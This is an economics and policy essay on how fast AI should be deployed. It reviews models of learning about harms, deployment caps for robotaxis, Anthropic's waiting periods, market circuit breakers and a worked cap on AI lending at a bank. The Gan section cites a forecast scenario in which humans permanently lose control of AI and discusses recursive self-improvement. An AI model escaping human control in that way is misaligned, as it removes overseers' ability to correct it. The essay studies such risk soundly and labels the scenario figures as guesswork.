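Even the full experiment would reveal more about oversight than about herding. One insurance office's mistakes don't force another to sell anything, so the study would miss harm that appears only when many firms fail together. Measuring that harm would require varying the pace of adoption across whole markets. There are too few markets for a good experiment, and no government is likely to let researchers speed up adoption in one on purpose, so researchers would have to rely heavily on simulations.

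## Economic models of the best speed of deployment

Firms and governments have to choose how fast to adopt AI without waiting for experiments like these. Economists have modelled this choice for a technology whose harms nobody yet knows. In their models, the best speed depends mainly on how the harms come to light and whether people can then stop using the technology.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

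In learning by waiting, people discover the harms over time even if the technology isn't deployed, for example through continued laboratory tests. In learning by doing, they discover the harms only by using the technology, as when a lending model's mistakes show up only in loans to real customers.

Suppose a technology is available for two periods and nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. With probability 0.7 it is good and brings a benefit of 10 a period at full scale. Otherwise it is bad and does harm of 30 a period. Full use from the start has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 a period, or −4 in total.

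Suppose people will learn after one period whether the technology is good, even if nobody uses it. It is then better to wait and use the technology only if it is good, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. If people can learn this only by using the technology, its expected value is still negative after waiting, so nobody uses it in the second period either and the total is 0. A pilot at 10 per cent of full scale is worth 5.9 on average. It loses 0.2 in the first period. In the second, full use of a good technology adds 7, and the pilot of a bad one, which cannot be withdrawn, subtracts 0.9.

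| | Time reveals the truth | Only use reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Full use at once | −4 | −4 |
| Wait one period | 7 | 0 |
| 10 per cent pilot, then decide | 5.9 | 5.9 |

This assumes that the pilot always exposes a bad technology. If it sometimes misses the problem, and people go ahead whenever it finds none, the pilot is worth running only if it detects a bad technology more than about 27 per cent of the time. A pilot at a few banks could easily do that for errors in individual loans, but perhaps not for herding.

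### Gradual adoption under the threat of disaster

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model learning by waiting across a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, each sector that has switched may be unable to switch back. The damage in those sectors is proportional to the technology's quality, so a more capable technology does more harm.

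Let μ be the probability that a disaster is still to come, and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming. Every quiet year is mildly good news:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

In their numerical example, μ starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes an average of 20 years to arrive. μ falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 per cent after 40.

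A sector should switch when its immediate gain in output exceeds its expected loss from a disaster:

gain in output now > μλ × η × loss if stuck

Here μλ is the current yearly chance of a disaster and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. As μ falls, more sectors pass this test, starting with those where the damage would be smallest. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up later, and in the example it takes about 40 years to reach every sector.

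In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the possible damage is large. When they raise the technology's growth rate from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

Much of this comes from assuming that a stuck sector stays stuck forever. The example discounts the future at 4 per cent a year, while the damage grows at the technology's own rate. Damage that starts at 1 a year therefore adds up to 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026), or about 71, at the lower growth rate, and to 500 at the higher one. If a stuck sector could free itself after 20 years, the totals would be about 17 and 20, and most of the reason for extra caution would disappear. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement should speed up adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. They stress that nobody knows the true values of their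 parameters, so the 40 and 60 years are illustrations.

In the model, pace can multiply a risk that capability creates. An economy that reaches 50 per cent adoption in 5 years has less time to discover a potential disaster than one that takes 30, so it is more likely to suffer one. The amount of damage depends on the technology's quality.

Private firms would adopt AI too fast in this model because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation, for instance, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. Keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen would change the order, while a single tax on all users would only slow adoption. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) argue in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that taxes have another problem, since regulators can't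 observe what developers believe about the risks. They propose that a regulator either allow a system's immediate release or require a restricted trial, and decide after the trial whether to release or withdraw it.

### When only use reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that harms come to light at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing. Under learning by doing in his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harmful technology's harms in the first period equals its level of use as a share of full scale, so use at 10 per cent of full scale would reveal them 10 per cent of the time.

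The table applies this rule to the payoffs from the two-period example and shows the best level of use in the first period.

| Chance that the technology is bad | Expected value per period at full scale | No learning possible | Learning by doing, use is permanent | Learning by doing, use can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +2 | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| 27% | −0.8 | 0% | 45% | 100% |
| 30% | −2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

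If use is permanent, the chance to learn makes an optimist more careful, because holding back some use is worthwhile in case bad news arrives. It can also persuade a mild pessimist to try a technology that would otherwise go unused. At odds of 30 per cent, the gamble is no longer worth taking. The earlier 10 per cent pilot was worthwhile at those odds only because it was certain to reveal the truth.

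If people can undo their use of the technology, they should adopt it fully at once in all three cases, since that reveals any harm soonest. When learning happens in the lab instead, Gans finds that the prospect of learning never justifies faster adoption. It makes an optimist slow down if use is permanent, and otherwise leaves first-period adoption unchanged.

The kind of learning that applies depends on the harm. Gans thinks that laboratory testing suits medicines and building materials but often misses how people change their behaviour. For example, generative AI might demotivate students at first and later give them better personal tuition. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his study, concludes that the case for a pause rests on learning during it. That is too narrow, because institutions could also use a pause to train staff and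 prepare fallbacks, even if they learned nothing new about the harms.

Gans's argument for full-scale adoption also depends heavily on the assumption that discovery rises in step with use. A small trial would reveal a fault that affects one loan in a hundred, so there would be little reason to expose every borrower to it. The argument is strongest for harms that appear only at scale, such as herding. But those may also be the hardest to undo, since a bank can't return to its old process in the middle of a crash that the new process helped cause.

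### A speed limit for a firm with private information

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning and adds a firm whose interests differ from society's. In each period t, the firm chooses a level ℓₜ, which can represent how far it has deployed or developed a technology. The level can never fall. A higher level benefits society if the technology is good and harms it if the technology is bad. Both the firm and the regulator learn more as the level rises and as time passes, but the firm may learn more than the regulator.

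The firm is also more willing to take risks, because it bears less of society's losses or captures more of the gains. Suppose that in the two-period example it receives the whole benefit of 10 but bears only a tenth of the harm. It then expects to gain 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 3 = 6.1 per period from full use, and will deploy at once even if waiting would reveal whether the technology is harmful. Over the two periods, the firm expects to gain 12.2 while society expects to lose 4.

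The regulator knows the odds and society's payoffs, but not what the firm will learn or exactly how much risk it likes. It can tax, subsidise or prohibit any path the firm might take. An adaptive speed limit is a series of caps, c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ … ≤ c_T, each based on what the regulator knows by then. The charge φₜ that the firm faces in period t is:

φₜ = 0 if ℓₜ ≤ cₜ, and φₜ = ∞ if ℓₜ > cₜ

The firm may therefore choose any level up to the cap. To set the caps, the regulator works out how fast it would go if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information. The resulting policy is φ\*. In the example, if the regulator can learn whether the technology is good or bad just by waiting, the cap is zero in the first period. In the second, it is 100 per cent for a good technology and zero for a bad one.

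**Theorem 1** states that no other policy has a better worst case. Let F be the firm's way of learning, U its preferences, V society's expected payoff given what the firm believes (μₜ), and β the discount factor. Then φ\* solves:

max over φ of min over (F, U) of E[Σ βᵗ⁻¹ V(μₜ, ℓₜ)]

The proof starts with a firm that knows only what the regulator knows. No policy can make such a firm do better for society than the regulator would do by running the technology itself, so that result is a ceiling on any guarantee. Koh and Sanguanmoo then show that φ\* always achieves at least as much. If the firm goes as fast as the caps allow, it does what the regulator would have done. If it goes more slowly, it must have a reason, such as private bad news or the hope of learning more before it commits. Since the firm likes risk more than society does, whatever makes it hold back is an even better reason from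 society's point of view. For a lower and a higher level in the same period:

V(lower) − V(higher) ≥ [U(lower) − U(higher)] ÷ g′(0)

The function g converts society's payoff into the firm's, and g′(0) is its slope just above zero. If the firm gains from the lower level, the right-hand side is positive, so society gains too. Most of the proof extends this comparison to later periods, where holding back also preserves the option to stop.

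**Theorem 2** concerns whether the regulator will keep its word. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where some replacement would do at least as well against every kind of firm and better against some. When there is a finite number of possible levels, φ\* is the only policy that is both time-consistent and has the best worst case over F and U:

{policies with the best worst case} ∩ {time-consistent policies} = {φ\*}

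A regulator could, for instance, impose the same caps and also pay firms to reach them. The worst case might be just as good, but the regulator would later want to cancel the payments, because without them some firms would stop earlier if they got bad news.

An extension covers harms that people can fix. A bad technology may turn good at a rate that stays the same or falls as the level increases, because harms are harder to repair at large scale. Waiting then allows time to write rules or develop safeguards as well as to learn. If a bad technology in the two-period example had a one in three chance of being fixed during a period of waiting, waiting would be worth 8 instead of 7. Both theorems still hold once the regulator accounts for this when setting the caps. Of all these results, this one comes closest to the control gap problem, because delay has value even when nobody learns anything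 about the harm.

The guarantee requires even a firm that already knows its technology is good to wait, which would leave society worse off by 10 in the example. The regulator also needs to know how bad the bad case is, which is a large part of the disagreement about AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

Despite its name, the policy caps the level of deployment at each date, not the increase between dates. If the caps were 10, 20 and 30 per cent, a firm that did nothing for two periods could jump to 30 per cent in the third. The jump itself does no harm in the model, because damage depends on the level and not on how suddenly the firm reached it. Anyone worried that staff can't absorb a sudden change would need a different rule.

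### Limiting danger and delay in AI development

Gan (2026), a different economist from Gans, studies the pace at which companies develop AI rather than the pace at which others adopt it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to limit delay enough that a rival doesn't catch up. In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and researching safety. Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, and the regulator must commit before finding out.

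In the model, the danger at any moment is:

[h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model and S is the stock of safety knowledge. h(F) is the danger of operating a model that capable, and k(F) is the danger of each step to a stronger one. Suppose a laboratory halves its speed and learns nothing about safety, so S stays the same. The danger from taking steps is half as intense but lasts twice as long, so its total doesn't change. The danger from operating the models lasts twice as long at the same intensity, so its total doubles. Going slower therefore increases the total danger unless someone uses the extra time to improve safety. In one of Gan's simulations, a rule that slows development raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing.

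His numbers follow a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that humans permanently lose control of it. The regulator allows a year's delay, so the transition can take up to 30 months. To stay under the danger cap, safety research must make the final model about 57 times less dangerous, which takes at least 17.2 months even with all computing power devoted to it. If the research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule can meet both the danger cap and the limit on delay.

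Gan also finds a plan that works if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the assumed value. The laboratory spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so development needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. At that minimum productivity, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent. But customers get no service for 30 months, so they lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years.

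These figures follow from the scenario, much of which is guesswork. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, far below 75 per cent.

### Why firms might hold back anyway

Firms have reasons to delay deployment even if they ignore harm to others. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait. Deployment has a cost that the firm can't recover, and it ties the firm to today's models. A pilot earns nothing immediately, but staff learn how to use whatever models come next. Waiting costs nothing, but staff don't learn from it. The paper discloses that Tewari works at a firm that invests in AI companies.

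When AI is expected to improve more, deploying it immediately can become less attractive relative to the alternatives. Whether it does depends on how much of the improvement an installed system can absorb without an expensive rebuild. In one of Tewari's examples, a system that can absorb only a fifth of the improvement is worth −0.10 if the firm deploys it now, compared with 0.12 for a pilot and 0.01 for waiting. When the expected quality of future models rises from 1.8 to 2.4 times today's, the value of deploying now rises by 0.11 and that of the pilot by 0.61. But if the system can absorb four fifths of the improvement, deploying now is best even at the lower forecast.

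A pilot beats waiting only if the skills it builds are worth more than it costs, which rules out a polished demonstration that teaches staff nothing lasting. These calculations also include only the firm's own costs and benefits, so the firm's best speed may still be too fast for society. In this model, firms deploy the most easily upgraded systems first. If those systems are also easier to move to another supplier, the fastest adopters could depend less on a single provider than slower ones do.

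### Undoing deployment, and rivals who ignore the limit

The models disagree about the best speed largely because they make different assumptions.

| Model | What goes fast or slow | How the danger becomes known | Can people go back? | What the regulator knows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Adoption across sectors | Through time | Some sectors can't | Roughly which sectors could do most harm | A planner, or firms that don't compete |
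| Gans | Adoption | Through use or time | Yes in one version, no in the other | The odds and size of the harm | A planner |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Deployment or development | Through use and time | No | The odds and payoffs, but not the firm's information or taste for risk | One firm |
| Gan | Development | Known in advance | Not after a catastrophe | Everything except how productive safety research is | One laboratory that follows the rule |
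| Tewari | Adoption by one firm | No harm to society in the model | Only by losing the set-up cost | There is no regulator | One firm |

The case for caution is much weaker if people can undo deployment. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model it disappears, since a sector with no risk of getting stuck with the new technology should switch as soon as that technology produces more than the old one. Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorems assume that the level of deployment never falls, so they don't cover this case. A limit on deployment could still help if the technology is likely to do harm before anyone can withdraw it. In the two-period example where the passage of time reveals whether the technology is bad, the option to withdraw raises the value of immediate full use from −4 to 5, but waiting is still worth 7. If the chance that the technology is bad were 20 per cent instead of 30, immediate full use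 would be worth 10 and waiting only 8.

None of these models accounts for deployment gradually becoming harder to undo, which probably happens as firms lose their old software and the staff who could use it. A regulator might do better to protect those fallbacks than to slow the rollout.

Rivals who ignore the limit are a bigger problem, because no model in the table predicts how they would respond. Gan represents the rival by a fixed deadline, and Tewari by a cost of entering the market late. Suppose two firms each supply half of the market in the original two-period example, time reveals the truth, and only one firm obeys a rule to wait. The half supplied by the firm that waits is worth 3.5 and its rival's half is worth −2, for a total of 1.5. The total would be −4 with no rule and 7 if both firms waited. But if all the customers move to the rival, the total is −4, the same as with no rule.

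When only use reveals the truth, a hasty rival can also benefit other firms, because they can watch what happens to it. In the example, learning the truth through a pilot costs 1.1 more than learning it for free. If everybody can see the result, each firm would rather someone else ran the pilot, so there may be no pilot unless a regulator pays for one.

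## Ways to limit the rate of deployment

A regulator who caps deployment has to specify what is being capped, which an economist can leave undefined in a model. The regulator needs something countable, such as vehicles, loans or orders per second, and has to decide who counts it and what would justify a higher limit.

Existing and proposed limits apply to the growth of AI capability, the integration of AI, or the speed at which AI systems operate. Only limits on integration directly affect its pace, and most of these cap how much AI is used or delay when its use begins, rather than slow the growth in use.

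### Caps on driverless vehicles

The closest thing to a true deployment rate limit applies to American cars without steering wheels. Federal safety standards assume a human driver, so a company that builds a car without manual controls needs an exemption. The law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) explains that a company with this exemption can charge for rides, but only with a limited number of vehicles and for a limited time. The regulator must generally find that the exemption is in the public interest and that the car is at least as safe as one that meets the standards.

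In July 2026 the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), granted such an exemption to Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary. According to Smart Cities Dive, it was the agency's first for paid public rides in purpose-built robotaxis, and it allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. The exemption runs until 31 July 2028 (NHTSA, 2026), so Zoox can deploy at most 5,000 vehicles under it.

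NHTSA combines this cap with a staged rollout. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* describes how a manufacturer starts under an initial authorisation and later asks the agency to expand it. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, and NHTSA will adjust the conditions based on how the vehicles behave. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Carrier Management (2026) that NHTSA could withdraw the exemption if it saw major safety problems.

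The size of each stage determines which faults it can reveal. Suppose a software fault causes one serious crash every 10 million miles, and each robotaxi drives 50,000 miles a year. A fleet of 100 would have about a 39 per cent chance of showing the fault within a year. A fleet of 2,500 would have about one such crash a month, so it would reveal the fault sooner but could have a dozen crashes in a year. Some faults also appear only in unusual conditions. TTNews' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* mentions a recent Zoox software recall over navigation in heavy smoke, a condition a small fleet might not encounter for years.

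The cap's main weakness is that it misses most driverless cars. Waymo, which dominates the American market, doesn't need this approval for its current fleet, so it could add 10,000 cars without using any of the allowance. NHTSA therefore counts cars without steering wheels, although much of the risk comes from the driving software, which Waymo's cars also have.

The cap may also stop limiting fleet size before anyone has decided that larger fleets are safe. NHTSA is rewriting the standards that assume a human driver, and says that individual exemptions may then be unnecessary. Its proposed brake standard would drop the requirement for hand or foot controls but keep the same stopping distances. Covington notes that the standard doesn't cover whether the software brakes at the right moment, which NHTSA treats as a separate question. The agency has begun work on standards for driving competence.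 If it removes the old requirements before those standards are ready, the cap will no longer limit deployment, for reasons unrelated to how well the cars drive.

Congress could also loosen the limit through either of two bills, neither of which is law. The SELF DRIVE Act would let developers remove manual controls, and a House panel advanced it by 12 votes to 11 in February, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). A separate draft bill would raise the annual cap from 2,500 to 90,000 vehicles, AlgeriaTech reports.

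A revised bill in Washington, DC, would limit each operator to 200 driverless vehicles (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). This would limit the level of each operator's deployment but not the rate, because an operator could put all 200 vehicles on the road on the first day. It also wouldn't limit the total number of vehicles, since ten operators could run 2,000.

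Another part of the bill may do more about the control gap. It would let the city set a ratio of remote human operators to vehicles. At one operator for every 20 vehicles, a company could expand as fast as it could hire and train operators, so supervision would grow with the fleet. But one operator can help 20 vehicles only if they need it at different times. If a power cut stopped all 200 vehicles at once, ten operators would have to deal with them.

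Voluntary limits appeal less to companies. In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew the previous administration's proposal for a voluntary national programme for driverless vehicles. Industry comments suggested that hardly anyone would have joined, and safety groups doubted that a voluntary scheme could do enough.

### Waiting periods and submission limits

For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei, the company's chief executive, calling this self-imposed limit an experiment and a first small step.

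This measure limits integration in order to control capability. The new model can already do the research, but Anthropic delays using it in one process. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei wants a law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend.

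*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimates of what these waits would achieve, with median results for two milestones.

| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

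These medians come from wide distributions. The estimate for the longer wait also rests on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. A real rule would need to specify which improvements count. If it covered only large advances, a laboratory could avoid the wait by making many small ones.

Häggström finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even on what he considers the optimistic assumption that Anthropic needs six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off, the waits would total only 12 weeks.

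A wait also delays the start of integration without slowing what follows. On day 15 Anthropic could use the new model in all its research projects. The wait is useful if staff spend it testing the model, but it ends on a set date whatever the tests find. Outsiders would also struggle to check compliance because, as Gan points out, a regulator enforcing the lag has to observe which model the laboratory's researchers are using.

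STOC, the computer science conference that limited authors to five submissions each, avoided that problem. Its organisers only count papers, so they don't need to know who used AI, and the public list with authors' names makes cheating easy to spot. But reviewers' time was scarce, and a cap per author doesn't limit the total number of papers they have to review. Submissions still roughly doubled. To keep the old workload, the organisers would have had to send only about 800 papers for review and turn away the other half unread, perhaps by lottery. A limit that reliably protects reviewers would therefore be much harsher on authors than STOC's.

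### Circuit breakers and order throttles

Stock exchanges have limited the speed of trading for decades. In the United States, a circuit breaker stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below its previous close. An order throttle caps how many orders a single firm's computers can send each second. Exchanges measure the index and the order rate automatically, so both limits work without anyone having to understand the algorithm that caused the problem.

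Breeden asked in her June 2026 speech whether AI trading agents need something similar. She said that regulators used to ask whether firms could use models well, and must now also ask whether the financial system can "observe and contain" the models' behaviour. She suggested that the simulations under way with other central banks could explore guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches, but didn't propose a particular design. Trading firms so far mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, so an AI-specific breaker would have little trading to halt today, though she warned that this could change quickly.

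An ordinary circuit breaker would interrupt a crash caused by AI agents, because it responds to prices, whoever is selling. A kill switch that stopped only AI agents would let people keep trading. But the exchange would need to know which orders came from AI, and firms might disagree about whether an order counted if a person had approved the agent's plan that morning. Switching off the agents could also make the fall worse, because if they made up half the buyers as well as half the sellers, everyone left would be trading in a much thinner market.

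Adrian (2026), of the International Monetary Fund, argues that circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well in private or fragmented markets, where no single exchange can halt trading. The bank deposits that worried the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr present the same problem. A bank could make AI agents wait a day before moving large sums, but customers who knew about the wait would have a reason to move their money earlier.

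Limits on operation may be the least burdensome protection against herding, even though they don't slow integration. They have almost no effect on an ordinary day, while a cap on integration is a burden every day.

### Limits on capability growth

Much of the recent argument about pacing AI concerns capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". This applies the reasoning behind the control gap to how quickly developers improve models, rather than how quickly customers adopt them.

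His follow-up two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, the waiting period described above, and pacing of the frontier. He still rejects stopping or pausing development altogether, because he thinks that a pause is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that the benefits are too large to give up.

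Anthropic also delayed the training of its next model, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. According to a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and no incident had prompted the decision.

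In the AI Futures Project's model, this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Research continues while the training run is on hold, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The group would prefer caps on the computing power that laboratories can use for AI research, which would slow the research itself.

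The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow and would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). At the rate METR reported in November, the length of the software tasks that models can complete would grow about 32-fold in that time.

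All these measures apply only to new models, so they don't slow the spread of existing ones. A bank that licensed a lending model in October could extend it to every branch during Anthropic's six-week delay. Amodei's plan would let the government block the release of a dangerous new model, but banks could keep installing the previous one.

Many supporters of pacing want to slow capability gains without slowing deployment. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, on an open letter about pacing. Eth says almost everyone who signed it wants better chatbots, doctors and science "and other forms of diffusion", but doesn't want superintelligence in 2027.

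Some capability limits could speed up integration. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory normally uses half of its computing power for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent to serve customers. One option from the AI Futures Project would pause capability research and give all the computing power to customers, which would more than double their share. Another would reserve at least 70 per cent for them. If a shortage of computing power is holding back adoption, either option would ease it. Firms delaying adoption because they expect a much better model next year, as in Tewari's analysis, would also have less reason to wait.

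The table sets out what each limit would require in practice.

| Instrument | What it acts on | Who measures it | What lifts it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 exempted vehicles a year | Integration | NHTSA | New safety standards or a new law | Misses driverless cars with steering wheels |
| Staged authorisation for Zoox | Integration | NHTSA, from Zoox's reports | Good performance on the road | Rare faults may not appear in early stages |
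| 200 vehicles per operator in Washington, DC (bill) | Integration | City government | A change in the law | No limit on the total or on sudden growth |
| 14-day wait before use in AI research | Integration | Anthropic | The date | No test to pass, and hard for outsiders to check |
| Five submissions per author | Integration | STOC's organisers | A new policy for a later year | No limit on the total |
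| Circuit breaker | Operation | Exchange | A set time | Weak in fragmented markets |
| Order throttle | Operation | Exchange | The next second | Many firms can still sell together |
| Six-week training delay | Capability | Anthropic | Better security and alignment | Research continues |
| Limits under the SAFE AI Act (draft) | Capability | Federal government | A government decision | No agreed scale for capability |

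### Encouraging adoption while monitoring it

Financial authorities have mostly chosen to encourage adoption and watch for problems. In her April letter to Parliament, Breeden wrote that the Bank of England was "proactively promoting the responsible adoption of new technologies". Late in 2025 the Bank held three meetings with banks and insurers to find out what was holding back their use of AI and how the Bank could help. The Financial Stability Board made sound practices for AI adoption a priority for 2026 and opened a consultation on them in June. Such practices can cover how to test a model and keep a fallback, which could shrink the control gap without slowing adoption.

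Governments are also pushing for faster deployment. Britain has its adoption plan for financial services, and NHTSA announced the Zoox exemption as part of a series of actions to speed up the deployment of driverless vehicles. The agency is thus limiting the rate of deployment while also trying to increase it. These aims don't necessarily conflict, because a company may expand more confidently if it knows what it has to show at each stage.

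There is a reasonable case for this policy. Nobody has yet shown that fast adoption does more harm than slow adoption at the same level of use, and people benefit from a working fraud detector or a safer car as soon as they start using it. But monitoring protects people only if it leads to action in time, and Breeden's letter doesn't give a level or rate of adoption at which the Bank would act.

Cornelia Holthausen of the European Central Bank is more concerned. Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026) reports her warning that rapid advances in technology pose several risks to financial stability. That warning supports slowing capability at least as directly as slowing banks' use of AI.

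A standby limit would be a compromise. Supervisors could announce now that a cap will begin if, say, 15 of a country's 60 banks come to rely on the same lending model. Until then, banks could adopt AI as fast as they liked. Supervisors would at least have to count the banks using each model, but some banks might hurry to install a model before the cap began.

### A cap on one bank's AI lending

Suppose a supervisor limits AI integration at a bank by capping the share of loan applications that AI approves or refuses without human review before the customer gets the result. That share may rise by at most 5 percentage points a quarter, so going from zero to 60 per cent takes at least three years. Unused allowance expires, so the bank cannot keep the share unchanged for a year and then raise it by 20 points at once. The adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo studied would permit such a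 jump.

Every quarter, independent auditors recheck 500 of the AI's decisions, chosen at random. The bank's loan officers make serious errors in 2 per cent of their decisions, or about 10 in 500. The bank may make the next increase only if the auditors find no more than 15 serious errors and its staff have managed a full day's applications without the AI.

A model as accurate as the loan officers would pass the audit about 95 per cent of the time. A model that made serious errors in 5 per cent of decisions would pass only about 2 per cent of the time. But one with an error rate of 3 per cent would pass more than half the time, so the audit is much better at stopping bad models than mediocre ones.

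Suppose that without the cap the bank would add 15 percentage points a quarter and reach 60 per cent in a year. If the model is as good as the loan officers and saves £40 a decision, the cap has no benefit and costs the bank £2.88 million in savings over three years, because the AI makes 72,000 fewer decisions.

If the model instead has the 5 per cent error rate, the cap limits the damage until somebody finds the fault and switches the model off. The figures in the table are based on a cost of £20,000 per serious error. The last column shows the probability of a faulty model above which the cap is worth having.

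| When the fault comes to light | Fewer decisions by the faulty model | Serious errors avoided | Break-even chance that the model is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one quarter | 3,000 | 90 | 63% |
| After two quarters | 9,000 | 270 | 36% |
| After one year | 30,000 | 900 | 15% |

The auditors would nearly always catch this fault after one quarter if they could recognise the errors on rereading the files. The cap would then add little to the audit, and would be worth imposing only if the bank's model was more likely than not to be faulty. The cap is more useful against faults that take a year to emerge, such as loans that look sensible until the borrower stops paying. It would help less with a fault that appears only in a recession, since the bank could pass twelve audits in a row and reach 60 per cent before the recession began.

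Counting AI decisions is also harder than counting cars. A loan officer might spend ten seconds on each application and click "approve" whenever the AI recommends it. On paper, a person has reviewed every loan, so the bank is using none of its allowance. The supervisor could check how often officers overrule the AI, but a low rate might mean either that the officers aren't paying attention or that the AI makes good recommendations.

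The bank could also stay within the cap while letting the AI decide most of its lending by value. Suppose 2,000 of its 10,000 monthly decisions are mortgages of £200,000 and the rest are personal loans of £10,000. If the AI decides all the mortgages and nothing else, it handles 20 per cent of the decisions and 83 per cent of the value. Capping the value instead would let the AI decide every personal loan almost at once, since they make up only 17 per cent of the total value. The supervisor probably needs a separate cap for each type of loan.

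The supervisor would also need a rule for updates. A bank whose supplier updated its model every quarter would never get past 5 per cent if each new version had to start again from zero. But if updates didn't count, a bank at 60 per cent could hand most of its lending to an untested version overnight. The supervisor could require the bank to run the old and new versions on the same applications for a few weeks, and to use the old one's decisions until the new one had passed an audit.

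Even a well-designed cap on each bank would do little about herding. If all 60 banks followed the rule with the same model, the country's reliance on that model would rise by 5 percentage points a quarter while every bank passed its audits. A second cap, on the share of national lending decided using any one model, would address this more directly. Auditing 60 banks would also require 30,000 rechecks a quarter, which would take about 50 full-time auditors if each could do ten a day. If the supervisor had only 20, the shortage of auditors would limit the pace of deployment more than the cap would.

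### Evasion and competition

A cap on banks gives an advantage to lenders that aren't banks. Suppose AI decides 10 per cent of banks' loans, the most the supervisor allows, and a fifth of all lending moves to online firms that automate everything. AI then decides 28 per cent of the country's loans, and the supervisor can't see the decisions made outside the banks. A rule that applied to anyone who lends to consumers would close this gap, but it would need a regulator with authority over all of them.

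Open-weight models create a different problem for each kind of limit. Breeden's speech cites evidence that they may lag the most advanced closed models by only four to eight months, and that people can breach their safeguards. If closed developers slowed down and open ones did not, the open models would soon catch up. A cap on a bank's lending decisions would be more effective in this case, because the supervisor examines the bank, whichever model it uses. But the cap would not limit criminals' use of AI, because they don't report to a supervisor.

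Competition between countries is the most common objection to slowing capability. Amodei says American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months, which leaves little room for delay. He thinks the United States can still take reasonable precautions, partly because it has other ways to slow China down (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Lifland disagrees that this would be enough. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States would need an agreement with China, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

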